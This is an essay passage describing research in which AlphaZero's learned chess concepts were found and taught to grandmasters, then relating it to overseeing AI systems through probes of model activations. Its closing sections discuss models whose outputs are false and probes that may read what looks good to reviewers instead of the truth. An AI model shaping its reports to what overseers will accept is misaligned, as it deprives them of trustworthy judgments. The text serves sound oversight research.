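The hidden answers in the experiments so far were things that people already had words for. AlphaZero is a better place to look for knowledge that people lack, because it learned chess without any human games and plays far better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that it had rediscovered many human chess concepts, which probes could read from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to people.

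They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations and used AlphaZero's search to find such directions. When the search chooses a line of play, it also leaves records of worse lines that it considered. The researchers assumed that the chosen line often increases some concept, such as how active the pieces are. They therefore looked for a vector **v**, with as few non-zero entries as possible, for which

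**v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ at every move *t*,

where **z**ₜ⁺ is the network's activations after *t* moves of the chosen line and **z**ₜ⁻ is its activations at the same point in a worse line. For a toy network with two neurons, suppose the activations are (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 2) along the chosen line and (3, 2), (3, 3) and (2, 4) along the other. The vector (1, 0), which reads only the first neuron, gives 3, 4, 5 against 3, 3, 2 and satisfies the condition. The vector (0, 1) doesn't. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

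Many of the resulting vectors apply to only one position or describe concepts that people already have, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They first chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed on the best move, which favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late. They then tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. For each one, they used a version that chose the same move as the final version in less than a fifth of the test positions. They trained it on some positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others. It learned much more from the concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, and reached a level that would otherwise have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

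This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The last filter compared how well each remaining vector could be built from the activations in AlphaZero's own games and from those in grandmasters' games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors because they could be built too well from the human games. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would survive both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn a few of the surviving concepts. They first solved four puzzles for each concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

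| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This weakened the opposing king's position enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. The players called such ideas "something new" and "not natural".

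Schut and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. The sample of four grandmasters was very small, and the new puzzles may have been easier. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. The researchers think this is less likely with such experienced players, but they can't rule it out. They had a good check for this with the AI student, which they compared with one trained on random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

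The experiment is still the most direct evidence that people can learn a concept that search found and nobody had understood. It also shows that they can do so without a verbal explanation. The researchers say it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common, so they taught it by example, much as a chess coach does. An overseer in IDA might learn an unfamiliar concept the same way and then use it to judge a model's work. Yudkowsky's one-day agents would struggle with this because they can't pass on a practised skill in a message.

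It is unclear how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn this way. The researchers chose concepts that another network could learn from examples, and they considered only those that a single direction in the activations could represent. Even after the lesson, the best players in the world missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves. If an aligned system had to rely on what its overseers had learned, it would play considerably worse than AlphaZero.

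### From known answers to judgments nobody can verify

A puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the answer key came from AlphaZero. That is reasonable in chess, because AlphaZero's results against other players show that its moves can be trusted. Grandmasters who doubt a concept can also try it in their own games and see whether they win more often. The knowledge was new to people, but they could check it, so it was already accessible in Christiano's sense.

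No such record exists for the judgments in his argument. An AI might judge, for example, that one of two plans would leave a person in a better position in ten years, taking into account whether anyone has been manipulating her. Developers could train a probe on plans simple enough for people to evaluate, as Mallen and colleagues trained theirs on Alice's easy questions, and then apply it to plans that nobody can follow. The probe might read the AI's own estimate of how good a plan is, or its prediction of how good the plan would look to a person. Farquhar and colleagues got both kinds of probe from the same model, and could tell them apart only because they knew which answers were wrong.

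The experiments make one part of the problem look easier than it did in 2020. Christiano expected that models would often lack a way to turn what they represent into something people can use. For ordinary facts, a weighted sum of a model's activations is often enough to read them out, even when the model's output is false. But language models learn from text that people wrote, which strongly favors representing the world in human terms. AlphaZero didn't learn from people, and it took an elaborate search to find some of its concepts, which still have no names. A future AI that learns mostly from results could be more like AlphaZero.

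Mallen and colleagues note that a method such as a probe can help even if it is no more accurate than people, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose reviewers and a probe each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 18% of the questions, which people can then examine more closely, and only about 1% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If the probe has learned to predict the reviewers' answers, they will never disagree, and 10% of the agreed answers will be wrong. Developers can measure how far the mistakes overlap on questions with known answers. On questions without known answers, complete agreement could mean that both are right or that the probe is repeating what the reviewers believe.
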